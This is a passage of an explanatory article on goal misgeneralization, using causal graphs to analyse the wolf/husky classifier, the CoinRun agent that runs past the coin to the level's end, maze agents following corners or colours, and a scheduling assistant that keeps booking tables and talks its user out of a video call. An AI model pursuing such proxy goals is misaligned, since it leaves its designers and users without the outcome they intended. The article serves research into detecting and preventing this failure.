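# Goal misgeneralization examples drawn as causal graphs: CoinRun, keys and chests, tree harvesting and cultural transmission

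## Goal misgeneralization and the causal graphs needed to draw it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure that appears when a trained AI system meets conditions that were absent from its training. The system keeps its skills but uses them for something its designers never wanted, even though the reward they trained it on was correct. Most of the research concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that depends on what happens, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The agent's policy is the rule it ends up with for choosing actions based on what it observes. In the best-known case, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), a video-game agent trained on levels where the coin always lay at the far right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere,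 the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

That agent could still play the game. Everything it did in training fitted both "get the coin" and "go right". The reward was for getting the coin, so that is the *intended goal*. Going right is a *proxy*, a different goal that led to nearly the same behaviour throughout training.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues count a policy as misgeneralizing its goal when it collects little reward at test time but still appears to pursue some goal. Low reward is easy to measure, but goal-directedness is harder to define, because any behaviour, even a stone's lying still, maximises some reward function, such as one that gives a point for exactly that behaviour.

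Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had worked out a way around this, and Langosco and colleagues borrow it. It sets two kinds of explanation against each other. A *device* is a plain mapping from inputs to outputs, with no purpose behind it. An *agent* is something that optimises a function. Take a trajectory $\tau$, the whole sequence of states and actions in one run, and work out how probable it is under each kind of explanation:

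$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$$

$$p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

The top line is the agent mixture, where $R$ ranges over candidate reward functions. The prior $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$ is the weight each candidate gets before the behaviour is observed, and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that something optimising $R$ would produce this run. A common choice makes that probability proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so it grows exponentially with the run's reward. The device mixture is built the same way from unoptimized policies $d$, using the probability that each policy produces $\tau$ when run. Goal misgeneralization then means low test reward together with $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$, on average over the policy's test runs. A goal contrived to fit one run doesn't distort this comparison,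 because it gets little or no prior weight. The posterior weight of $R$ is proportional to $p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$, so the same quantities can also be used to rank the candidate goals after the behaviour is observed.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20-by-20 gridworld, small enough to compute both sums, using four kinds of scripted walk. The in-distribution walk takes the shortest path from a random start to a fixed goal square. For goal misgeneralization, they moved the goal to a random square, but the walk still heads for the old one. The capability failure imitates a policy that has memorised a single route. It starts at a random square and wanders for 50 steps, and it follows the memorised route to the goal only if it crosses that route. The robust walk goes to the goal wherever it is. Lower numbers in the two middle columns mean a better explanation.

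| Walk | $-\log p_{\rm agt}$ | $-\log p_{\rm dev}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The aimless walks favour a device by about fourteen to one. The misgeneralizing and robust walks both score 0.9999, as they should, because both head competently for a square. Only the reward shows which walk heads for the right square, so the definition needs both halves.

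This check shows that the formula sorts clear-cut walks, which were written by hand to imitate each behaviour and not produced by a trained network. Langosco and colleagues grant that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to write down and that the sums soon become intractable in larger environments. For their video-game agents, they instead name a plausible proxy, judge informally whether the behaviour fits it, and concede that other goals might fit too.

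*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the other standard definition, which applies to any learning system and does not use mixtures. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if it would do the task well there after a small amount of tuning relative to learning the task from scratch, such as a better prompt or a short further training run. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does that task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, at test, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal or to want anything.

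The two definitions disagree about incapable agents. Suppose the goal square now lies behind a door, and the policy, which never learned to open doors, walks to the old square. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization because reward is low and the walk is goal-directed. Shah and colleagues would count it only if brief tuning were enough to teach the policy about doors; otherwise they would call it a capability failure. Their definition seems closer to what people worry about, which is a system that could have done the right thing. However, it requires that the policy can be tuned "quickly" without giving a threshold, and they call their notion of capability provisional.

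In goal misgeneralization, the designers specify the reward correctly, but the agent scores badly on it at test time. When the reward itself is wrong, the agent instead scores well by doing something its designers dislike.

Neither definition predicts which goal training will produce. Shah and colleagues state that their framework shows only that two goals both fit the training data. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists a predictive understanding as missing, and tries to develop one by training agents, placing them in front of two objects and counting how often they pick each.

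Both definitions rely on the idea that some other goal "went along with" the intended one. Langosco and colleagues list this as a prerequisite: there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but stops correlating with it at test. Two variables can correlate because one causes the other, because something else causes both, or because of how someone selected the cases. To know which change will break the correlation, we need to know which of these produced it, and a causal graph records this.

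### A classifier that learned snow

A small example is enough to introduce all the vocabulary. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Its makers hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if the picture had snow, or a light background at the bottom, and a husky otherwise. The animal's colour, position and pose made no difference. The makers had deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people could detect the fault.

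The classifier can stand in for the agents in the richer cases because each part of the example has a counterpart in them, though it is barely an agent and labelling a photograph is barely a goal. The variable $G$ is the feature the reward depends on (the animal, 1 for wolf and 0 for husky), $P$ is the proxy feature (1 for snow, 0 for bare ground), $A$ is the agent's action (the label it gives), $R$ is the reward (1 for a correct label), and $E$ is the settings of the environment, here the rule for letting photographs into the collection. The variable $S$ is 1 if a photograph gets in.

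A *structural causal model* consists of such variables, one equation for each, and some random noise. In the definition that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, take over from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and a noise term of its own. The noise terms are independent of one another, and the equations never run in a circle. For the wolves and huskies, a reconstruction from the stated selection rule looks like this:

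- $G = N_G$: whichever animal the photographer happened to meet.
- $P = N_P$: whatever was on the ground.
- $S = 1$ if $E$ is "take everything", or if $E$ is "take only matches" and $P = G$; otherwise $S = 0$.
- $A = P$: the rule the classifier learned.
- $R = 1$ if $A = G$; otherwise $R = 0$.

The graph follows mechanically. Draw an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the equation of the second.

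```
E ──→ S ←── G ──→ R
      ↑           ↑
      P ───→ A ───┘
```

The graph has no arrow between the animal and the snow because the model treats them as independent. Wolves and snow are correlated only among the photographs that someone selected.

An *intervention* replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. A *hard* intervention sets the variable to a constant. For example, $do(P=1)$ gives every photograph snow, whatever its noise term would have produced. A *soft* intervention substitutes a different rule, which may still involve chance or other variables. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a weather-reporting AI whose temperature readings average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5. Moving it to hotter countries, with an average of 20°C and a standard deviation of 4, changes the distribution of one variable and leaves the rest of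 the model the same.

Suppose, using invented counts, that the makers start with 40 candidate photographs, ten of each combination, and keep the 20 that match. They then edit those 20, painting snow in or out. Because they edit after choosing, all 20 stay in the set.

| Photographs | Wolf, snow | Wolf, no snow | Husky, snow | Husky, no snow | Labelled "wolf" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
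| All candidates | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 of 40 |
| Chosen for training | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 of 20 |
| Chosen, then $do(P=1)$ | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Chosen, then $do(P=0)$ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 of 20 |
| Chosen, then a soft change | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 16 of 20 |

On the 20 chosen photographs, the rule $A = P$ gets every answer right. So does $A = G$, the rule the makers would have wanted from a serious classifier, so no score on those photographs can distinguish the two. If snow were painted into every picture, the snow rule $A = P$ would answer "wolf" all 20 times and get every husky wrong, while a classifier that went by the animal would still get all 20 right.

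The table also shows why observing snow differs from adding it. Every chosen photograph with snow contains a wolf, so $\Pr(G=1 \mid P=1) = 1$. Painting snow into the photographs doesn't change which animal they show, so $\Pr(G=1 \mid do(P=1))$ is one half. Only this interventional probability measures the effect of snow, since the observed one results from how the photographs were chosen.

A photograph on which the two rules give different answers is a *distinguishing situation*. The training set has none, but after $do(P=1)$ they make up half of it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formally defines a shift from training to deployment as "proxy-distinguishing" when distinguishing situations make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

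With the soft change in the last row, eight in ten wolves and two in ten huskies appear with snow, and the classifier still gets 16 of 20 right. *Why Should I Trust You?* reports an experiment with the same accuracy, in which 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions. The classifier got eight right and mislabeled one wolf without snow and one husky with snow. Ten of the students trusted it, and only 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw which parts of each picture drove the label, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, but a proxy that is right four times in five is evidently hard to spot from the predictions alone.

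### Same counts, different causes

Snow was associated with wolves because the selection of cases depended on both, a pattern well known in epidemiology. In the terms of *A counterfactual approach to bias and effect modification*, $S$ is a selection variable, meaning that it is a common effect of two others. Looking only at the selected cases creates an association between those two that exists nowhere else.

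The same 20 photographs could have come about differently. Suppose nobody selected anything, but the wolves all live in the north, where there is snow, and the huskies all live in the south, where there isn't. Region then causes both the animal and the snow, so it is a *confounder* in the strict sense, a common cause that makes two variables correlate though neither causes the other. Or suppose a studio puts down artificial snow whenever it photographs a wolf. Then the animal causes the snow, and there is no confounder or selection.

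```
selection:     G ──→ S ←── P
confounding:   G ←── E ──→ P
causation:     G ─────────→ P
```

All three give ten snowy wolves and ten snowless huskies, so a classifier trained on any of them would be equally likely to learn to rely on snow. Painting snow in or out of the pictures would expose this reliance equally well in each case, because a hard intervention on snow removes all the arrows into it, as *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) shows in its own graphs. Without painting, a different everyday event would expose it in each case: someone stops selecting in the selected collection, a wolf goes to a southern zoo in the confounded one, or the snow machine breaks in the studio. People commonly call all three "spurious correlation" and often "confounding", but only one of them involves confounding.

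*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) points out that seeing both the original and the shifted distribution is not always enough to work out which shift took place, since two different shifts can turn the same original distribution into the same new one.

We need three more terms. The first is *mediator*, a variable through which one thing causes another. The classifier receives only pixels, so snow affects the label through the pixels, which are the mediator. Blocking the pixels, for example by giving the classifier a blank image, removes all of snow's influence on the label.

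An *effect modifier* changes how strongly one variable affects another. The classifier responded to the bottom of the picture, so suppose someone crops the bottom off. Let $C$ be 1 for a cropped photograph and rewrite the label's equation as $A = P(1-C)$. Adding snow then flips the label from husky to wolf when $C = 0$ but does nothing when $C = 1$. An ordinary causal graph can't show this, because it would have the same arrows from $P$ to $A$ and from $C$ to $A$ if the two effects simply added up. *A proposal for capturing interaction and effect modification using DAGs* describes the same problem in medical graphs, which don't show that a gene matters only to patients who take a certain drug. The equation does contain this information, so it has to be given alongside the graph.

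Finally, some features never vary in training. If all 20 photographs show daylight, daylight can't correlate with anything because it is constant, but the classifier may well still go wrong at night. Shah and colleagues call such features "fixed". They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user who liked to see her friends there. The absence of a pandemic was a fixed feature of its training. After the pandemic begins, the assistant keeps booking tables and even talks the user out of a video call.

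### Rules as nodes

In the selection graph, $E$ is the rule that determined which photographs were included, not a property of any one photograph, so changing it changes the whole collection. Nodes like this are called *mechanism nodes*, and with them the graph itself can show how training and test differ.

The tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) draws an image classifier this way. The graph has nodes for the image, the true label and the predicted label, plus nodes for the distribution of animals, the distribution of backgrounds, the process that generates images, the labelling function, the loss function and the classifier's policy. A shift in the data is then a change in only a few of these additional nodes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal version, in which every ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism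 node as a parent, and that node fixes how the variable depends on its other causes.

The policy also has a mechanism node, and arrows can lead into it. During training, the rule for admitting photographs shaped the rule for labelling them. It matters a great deal whether that arrow still holds when the environment changes, as an example from Kenton and colleagues shows. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. Suppose the cheese rule then changes, so that the cheese is on the right with probability only 0.1. A mouse that learns about the change before settling on a policy will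 go left and still win the cheese with probability 0.70, while a mouse whose policy is already fixed will go right and win it with probability 0.30.

Kenton and colleagues call the former a pre-policy intervention and the latter a post-policy intervention. The coin experiment was post-policy because the researchers changed the levels without training the agent on the new ones.

The agents-and-devices test and the definition in *Discovering Agents* give different answers about whether a misgeneralizing policy is an agent, mostly because they use the word differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues) roughly defines an agent as something that would switch to another policy if its actions began to have different effects. By that standard a frozen policy generally isn't an agent, though the training process that produced it is. The agents-and-devices test measures how well a goal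 accounts for the steps of a run, and it gives a walk to the old goal square a score of 0.9999 for being an agent. A misgeneralizing policy passes this test because it acts coherently within each run, but it doesn't meet the *Discovering Agents* definition because it doesn't adapt when the world changes.

### Four questions

With this vocabulary, one can put the same four questions to any reported case.

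1. What does the reward depend on?
2. What went along with it in training?
3. By what causal route?
4. Which equation did the test change?

In the wolf and husky example, the reward depends on the animal. Snow was correlated with the animal in training because the makers of the training set selected only photographs in which the animal and background matched. The ten test photographs were selected under a looser rule that allowed one wolf without snow and one husky with snow. The test therefore changed the equation for selection, $S$, but not the equations for animal, snow or label.

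The reward function answers the first question. The second has no complete answer, because any number of features may have correlated with the animal, including ones nobody thought of. The classifier also treated light backgrounds as snow, so "snow" is a slightly inaccurate name for its proxy, and distinguishing the two would require an image such as a husky on pale sand. For photographs, answering the third question means finding out who took them, where, and who selected them. In a video game, a program generates the levels, so the causal route can be read from the program's rules.

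## CoinRun: a coin that was always at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a single coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents handle levels they were not trained on. The character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. Only the coin earns a reward, and the level ends when the character collects it or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. Researchers can therefore produce as many levels as they like and hold some back for testing.

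Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on a version of CoinRun in which the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. Its only input was the current screen frame, and it had no memory of earlier frames. By the end of training, it dodged obstacles and finished levels competently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the agent as a famous case of a model producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

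### The equations

The levels differ in their platforms, pits, monsters and other hazards, so the agent had to learn to play rather than memorise a route. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The model below is reconstructed from the game's published rules, with positions counted in columns from the left edge.

- $E = N_E$: the layout that the seed happens to produce.
- $P = \mathrm{end}(E)$: the column where the level ends.
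- $G = P$: the column where the generator puts the coin.
- $A = \pi(E, P, G)$: the route the agent takes, which its policy $\pi$ works out from the screen.
- $R = 10$ if the route $A$ reaches the coin at $G$; otherwise $R = 0$.

```
E ──→ P ──→ G ──→ R
│     │     │     ↑
└─────┴─────┴─→ A─┘
```

The lines that join at the bottom all lead into $A$, because the layout, the end of the level and the coin can all appear on the screen and so affect what the agent does. A "reach the coin" policy computes a route to $G$. A "go right" policy runs right until the wall at $P$ stops it. The coin does not appear in the "go right" policy's equation, so its graph has no arrow from $G$ to $A$.

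If one level ends at column 50 and another at column 70, the coin is at column 50 in the first and column 70 in the second. The coin's position and the end of the level both vary, but the gap between them, $G - P$, is zero in every training level. More levels of the same kind add new pits and monsters, but the gap stays zero.

The end of the level determines where the coin goes, so no third variable is needed to explain why the two coincide. Nor did anyone select the levels, as the makers of the wolf and husky set selected photographs. The proxy causes the rewarded feature here, the reverse of the photographer's studio with the snow machine. We could instead draw separate arrows from the layout to the end and to the coin, which would make the layout a confounder. The two graphs imply different results if someone lengthens a level and changes nothing else. Under the rule "put the coin at the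 end", the coin would move too, so the arrow from $P$ to $G$ is the more natural reading.

Carey and colleagues had already drawn a briefer diagram of the case. It labels the coin's position and three mechanism nodes, which represent the distribution of coin positions, the reward function and the policy. They use it to argue that a constant coin position hides a causal link. The reconstruction adds a label for the end of the level, which their diagram lacks, because the agent may have been following the end.

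### Moving the coin

For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random place that the character could reach. This replaces one equation:

$$G = P \quad\longrightarrow\quad G = \text{a random accessible place in } E$$

An arrow from $E$ to $G$ replaces the arrow from $P$ to $G$, since the layout determines which places are accessible. This is a soft intervention on the coin's position, so the coin is still worth 10 and the policy is still the one that training produced.

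Some invented levels show what the change does to the two policies. Suppose that both policies play well enough to survive.

| Level | End $P$ | Coin $G$ | "Reach the coin" | "Go right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50 | 50 | Finishes at 50, reward 10 | Finishes at 50, reward 10 |
| Training | 70 | 70 | Finishes at 70, reward 10 | Finishes at 70, reward 10 |
| Test, coin on a high ledge | 50 | 20 | Finishes at 20, reward 10 | Runs to 50, reward 0 |
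| Test, coin on the only path | 50 | 30 | Finishes at 30, reward 10 | Finishes at 30, reward 10 |

The policies earn the same reward on every training level. In a test level with the coin on a high ledge, the "go right" character passes underneath, runs to the wall and stays there until time runs out. If the coin is instead on the only path, the character bumps into it and collects the full reward. So only the level with the ledge is a distinguishing situation, even though the coin has moved in both test levels. If the coin lies on the character's path in a share $h$ of test levels, "go right" earns an average reward of $10h$, which need not be small.

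The trained agent behaved much as if it were following the rule "go right", and this failure evidently doesn't depend on one training run or one network. Shah and colleagues found the same behavior when they repeated the test with a different training algorithm, a network that had memory, almost 100 million training levels and ten separate training runs. In their published videos, the agent still dodges monsters on its way to the end, and then time runs out and it gets no reward. Two of the original experimenters also tested a model that other researchers had trained and published (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*). That model also ran to the end unless it hit the coin by accident.

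Changing a different equation produces a different kind of failure. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues altered the contrast of the image the agent received, which changes how the screen represents a level but not where the coin is. They present the result as a capability failure, meaning that the agent's skills did not carry over to the altered image.

### A chain instead of a map

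A reader's comment on *Models Don't Get Reward*, an essay about how training shapes agents, proposes another graph. Its nodes are events during a run instead of positions in a level:

```
move right ──→ get the coin ──→ get reward
```

Getting the coin is a mediator here, meaning that moving right leads to the coin and the coin leads to reward. The commenter compares this chain with a shorter one that leaves out the coin, so that moving right leads directly to reward. Both chains predict the same training data, because an agent that got to the end always got the coin. The commenter suggests that training may be biased towards the shorter chain because it is simpler to describe. Such a bias would explain the result, but nobody has tested for it in this agent.

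The chain is compatible with the graph of positions. Let $C$ be 1 if the agent gets the coin, which happens when the route $A$ reaches $G$. During training $G = P$, so $C$ is 1 whenever $A$ reaches $P$, and moving right always gets the coin. The arrow from "move right" to "get the coin" therefore holds only while the generator keeps putting coins at the end. The coin's position is an effect modifier because it changes how much moving right helps the agent get the coin. The chain leaves this variable out, so it has no node for the test to act on and can show that the arrow became unreliable but not why.

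However, the chain shows more clearly than the map that moving right caused reward in training, in the interventional sense. If someone had taken over the controls on the training levels and steered the character safely to the right every time, they would have collected every coin. "Spurious correlation" is therefore a poor description of the relationship. Snow was different, because painting snow around a husky never made "wolf" the correct label. An agent that learns by acting can discover what its actions cause, but this one had no way to discover that the effect depended on a rule for placing coins, because the rule never changed while it was learning.

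*Models Don't Get Reward* describes reward as a signal that the training procedure uses to adjust the model, not something the model receives to enjoy or pursue. Training on CoinRun therefore favours both "move towards the coin" and "always move to the right", since both lead to the actions that the procedure reinforces. In the graph, no arrow runs from $R$ back to $A$ within a level. Zero rewards at test can't change the agent's behaviour, because the agent doesn't observe them and training has stopped.

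### Direction, wall or place

"Go right" has so far stood for several goals that were indistinguishable in every training level. The agent might have been moving in a fixed direction, or heading for the wall beside the coin or the place where levels end. Langosco and colleagues suggest it may have been looking for a tall wall facing left.

We need two more variables to separate these goals. Let $W$ be the wall, which the generator puts at $P$, and let $X$ be the character's position. The position depends on the agent's actions and on the wall, because a solid wall stops the character. A separate arrow, from $W$ to $A$, represents the agent's view of the wall. Each of the following changes alters one arrow, and the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour.

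| Change | Arrow altered | If the agent follows the coin | If it follows the wall | If it follows a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin moved | End to coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the wall | Runs right until the wall stops it |
| Wall made permeable | Wall to character's position | Goes to the coin | Stays at the wall or returns to it | Runs through the wall |
| Coin made invisible | Coin to agent's actions | Gets the coin less often | Gets it as often as before | Gets it as often as before |

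Moving the coin can't show whether the agent is trying to reach the end wall or just to move right, because either way it ends up pressed against the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This counts against the idea that the agent was heading for the wall or for the place where the level ends, since it ran past both.

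Going through the wall is not very informative by itself, because an agent trying to stay in contact with a solid wall would also push right, and that habit would carry it through a permeable one before it could do anything else. It is more informative that the agent didn't come back, but the screen beyond the wall shows scenes that never occurred in training, so behaviour there may not reveal much about what the agent followed before. "Move right" fits the evidence best, but it is a rather thin goal. A simple mapping that jumps when a hazard is near and otherwise presses right might also fit much of this behaviour, and it would count as a device in the agents-and-devices test.

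The agent's network had two outputs. The *actor* selects the next action, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. But as jbkjr and Langosco point out, the actor does not use those estimates when selecting an action, so its choices can conflict with them.

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic responded to by comparing its estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. This tests the arrow from the coin to the critic's estimate and doesn't involve the actor. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate, and the maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. They acknowledge that the coin might still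 have mattered somewhat.

The permeable wall revealed the disagreement between the critic and the actor. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept going through it. A single network had thus learned two proxies, with the critic valuing the wall and the actor moving right. So even if the critic had learned the true value of the coin, the actor might not go and get it.

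Earlier evidence about the critic was less clear. jbkjr and Langosco applied interpretability tools, which try to work out what a network's internal signals respond to, to the published model. The critic appeared to attach positive value to the coin on ordinary levels, but generally not on levels where the coin had been moved. On those levels, signals that had responded to coins responded instead to combinations such as a coin and a buzzsaw, or a coin and coloured ground, so the network's detection of coins seemed to depend on what was around them. Jacob Hilton, first author of the article that had introduced the model, commented that the model came from the original CoinRun, while the levels with moved coins came from a later edition that lacks some grey squares in the corner of the screen. The comparison therefore changed two equations at once, one for the coin's position and one for how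 the screen is drawn, and we can't tell from it which change altered the signals. Hilton still had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

Shah and colleagues removed the arrow from the coin to the agent's actions by making the coin invisible at test. They used their original agent, which had been trained with the coin always at the end of the level. The coin was still in the game, and the agent still got the reward if the character touched it. If the agent had been finding the coin by sight, its reward would have fallen. The reward was nearly identical, so they concluded that the agent had been getting its coins by running into them.

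### Did the coin have any influence at all?

Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that ignored the coin would hit it by accident, and used this as a baseline for full misgeneralization. Their agent missed the coin and ran to the end somewhat less often than the baseline, even when every training level had the coin at the end. This suggests that seeing the coin slightly influenced the agent, while the invisible-coin test suggests that it had almost no effect.

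The counting method may explain part of the difference. Langosco and colleagues count a case of goal misgeneralization only when the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level. An agent that misses the coin because it dies or gets stuck on the way does not add to the count. An agent that sometimes fails like this could therefore score below a baseline while ignoring coins, depending on how well the baseline policy survives.

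Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A hand-written policy that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin 55.50% of the time. Sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points, so the gap of 3.63 points is unlikely to be luck. Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the trained agent did better simply because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. When they watched it play, it ran past coins, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

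A trained agent and a hand-written one differ in skill as well as in whether they respond to coins, so comparing them doesn't isolate the coin's effect. Armstrong and colleagues note that their baseline isn't the one Langosco and colleagues used, so the figures can't be combined either. The invisible-coin test suits this question better because it keeps the same agent, with the same skills, and removes only the sight of the coin. But "nearly identical" rewards are still consistent with a small effect, and Shah and colleagues had trained a different network with a different algorithm.

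Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that does seek the coin. They used a proprietary algorithm to derive two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and asked a person to choose between them. They then trained the agent further on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function in place of the real reward. This agent got 71.70% of the coins, turning back for those it had passed. The ordinary agent's lead over the baseline is less than a quarter of this agent's lead, and some or all of that smaller lead may be due to skill.

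The coin evidently had little influence on where the ordinary agent went. It may have had none, but the graph can't show how weak an influence is, because an arrow is either present or absent. The reward alone also tells us little about where the agent was heading. An agent that gets the coin 59% of the time would average 5.9 out of 10 in the original scoring, even if it mostly ran into coins on its way to somewhere else.

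### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues also ran two experiments in a maze game in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese placed at a random spot. In one, they trained an agent on mazes with the cheese always in the top right corner, then tested it on mazes with the cheese at random spots. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

The equations have the same form as in CoinRun. Let $P$ be the corner and $G$ the position of the cheese. The training generator sets $G = P$, and the test replaces that equation with a random draw. But the proxy is different, because a mouse can't get through a maze by following a rule about direction. The route to the top right corner changes with every maze and often leads left or down first. To reach the corner reliably, the agent has to navigate towards a place, so it is a better example of a competently pursued goal than the CoinRun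 agent.

The difference also matters for explaining why training produced these proxies. jbkjr and Langosco had proposed that both agents preferred a simple use of the controls, moving as far right, or as far towards the corner, as possible. A reader, adamShimi, objected that navigating to a corner seems much more complex than always moving right. By 2022, Langosco and colleagues were describing the maze agent's proxy as a location and the CoinRun agent's as a direction. The maze agent still used the corner as a proxy when the cheese in training was only somewhere near it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a similar maze to study how much training variety is needed to prevent this.

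### A yellow line

The other maze experiment has a different causal structure. Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line at a random spot, so no location could serve as a proxy. At test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose by colour or by shape.

In training, every target was a yellow line. Leaving background textures aside, the target's square had both the colour and the shape, and the other squares had neither, so the two were correlated across the squares within a maze. They couldn't be correlated across mazes because neither varied from one maze to the next. For any given square, let $T$ be 1 if the target is there and 0 otherwise.

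```
colour P ←── T ──→ shape G
             │
             ↓
       A ──→ R
```

The target's presence causes both the yellow colour and the line shape on the square, and neither causes the other. This is confounding in the strict sense, unlike the relationship between the coin and the end of the level. The test replaces the equations for colour and shape, so that one object has only the yellow colour and the other has only the line shape.

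The graph has no arrow from shape to reward, because the game rewards the agent for touching the target regardless of what it looks like. Calling shape the intended goal is the designers' decision, which the reward function doesn't encode. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that going to the gem is goal misgeneralization if the agent is meant to collect lines. In CoinRun, the reward function does specify the coin as the goal, since it rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it is.

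The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, not counting runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach it. In an earlier version, jbkjr and Langosco trained an agent on a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star. Both results seem to show a preference for colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the line and the gem in this test also differed in visibility. The game shrinks the picture from 512 pixels a side to 64 before the agent receives it, which made the thin line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. An agent can't head for a line that is missing from its picture, so this difference may explain some of the apparent preference for colour.

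To remove this problem, they built a simpler version with a five-by-five maze, no dead ends, and new lines and gems that stayed visible in the shrunken picture. They also measured how often an agent touches an object by accident. A trained agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which set each network's starting weights and training levels. As before, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line to the gem, while others still preferred the gem.

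The explanation is how a computer stores colour. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. Against a black background, a red line doesn't show up in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel should choose either a green line or a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and found that the preference for the green line accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference for the yellow gem. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that shape mattered to it too.

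"Colour" was therefore too coarse a name for the proxy, as "go right" was in CoinRun. The target's presence caused a red-channel signal, a green-channel signal and a shape, and an agent could rely on any of them. Agents trained with the same game, reward and procedure could rely on different features depending on the random seed. The environment's graph shows which features could have served as a proxy, but not which one a particular network will use. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their simplified maze may be too uniform for agents to learn anything general about colour or shape, and that more complex agents may have real preferences. They also found a rare outcome in their own setup, where exactly one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line.

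## Keys and chests: a means to the reward pursued for its own sake

The keys-and-chests game takes place in a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by walking onto it, and opens a chest by walking onto it with at least one key in its inventory. Opening a chest uses up one key. Each opened chest earns a reward, and keys earn nothing. The agent therefore can't earn any reward without collecting keys, which are the proxy here, whereas in CoinRun the coin and the end of the level coincided only because a generator put them together.

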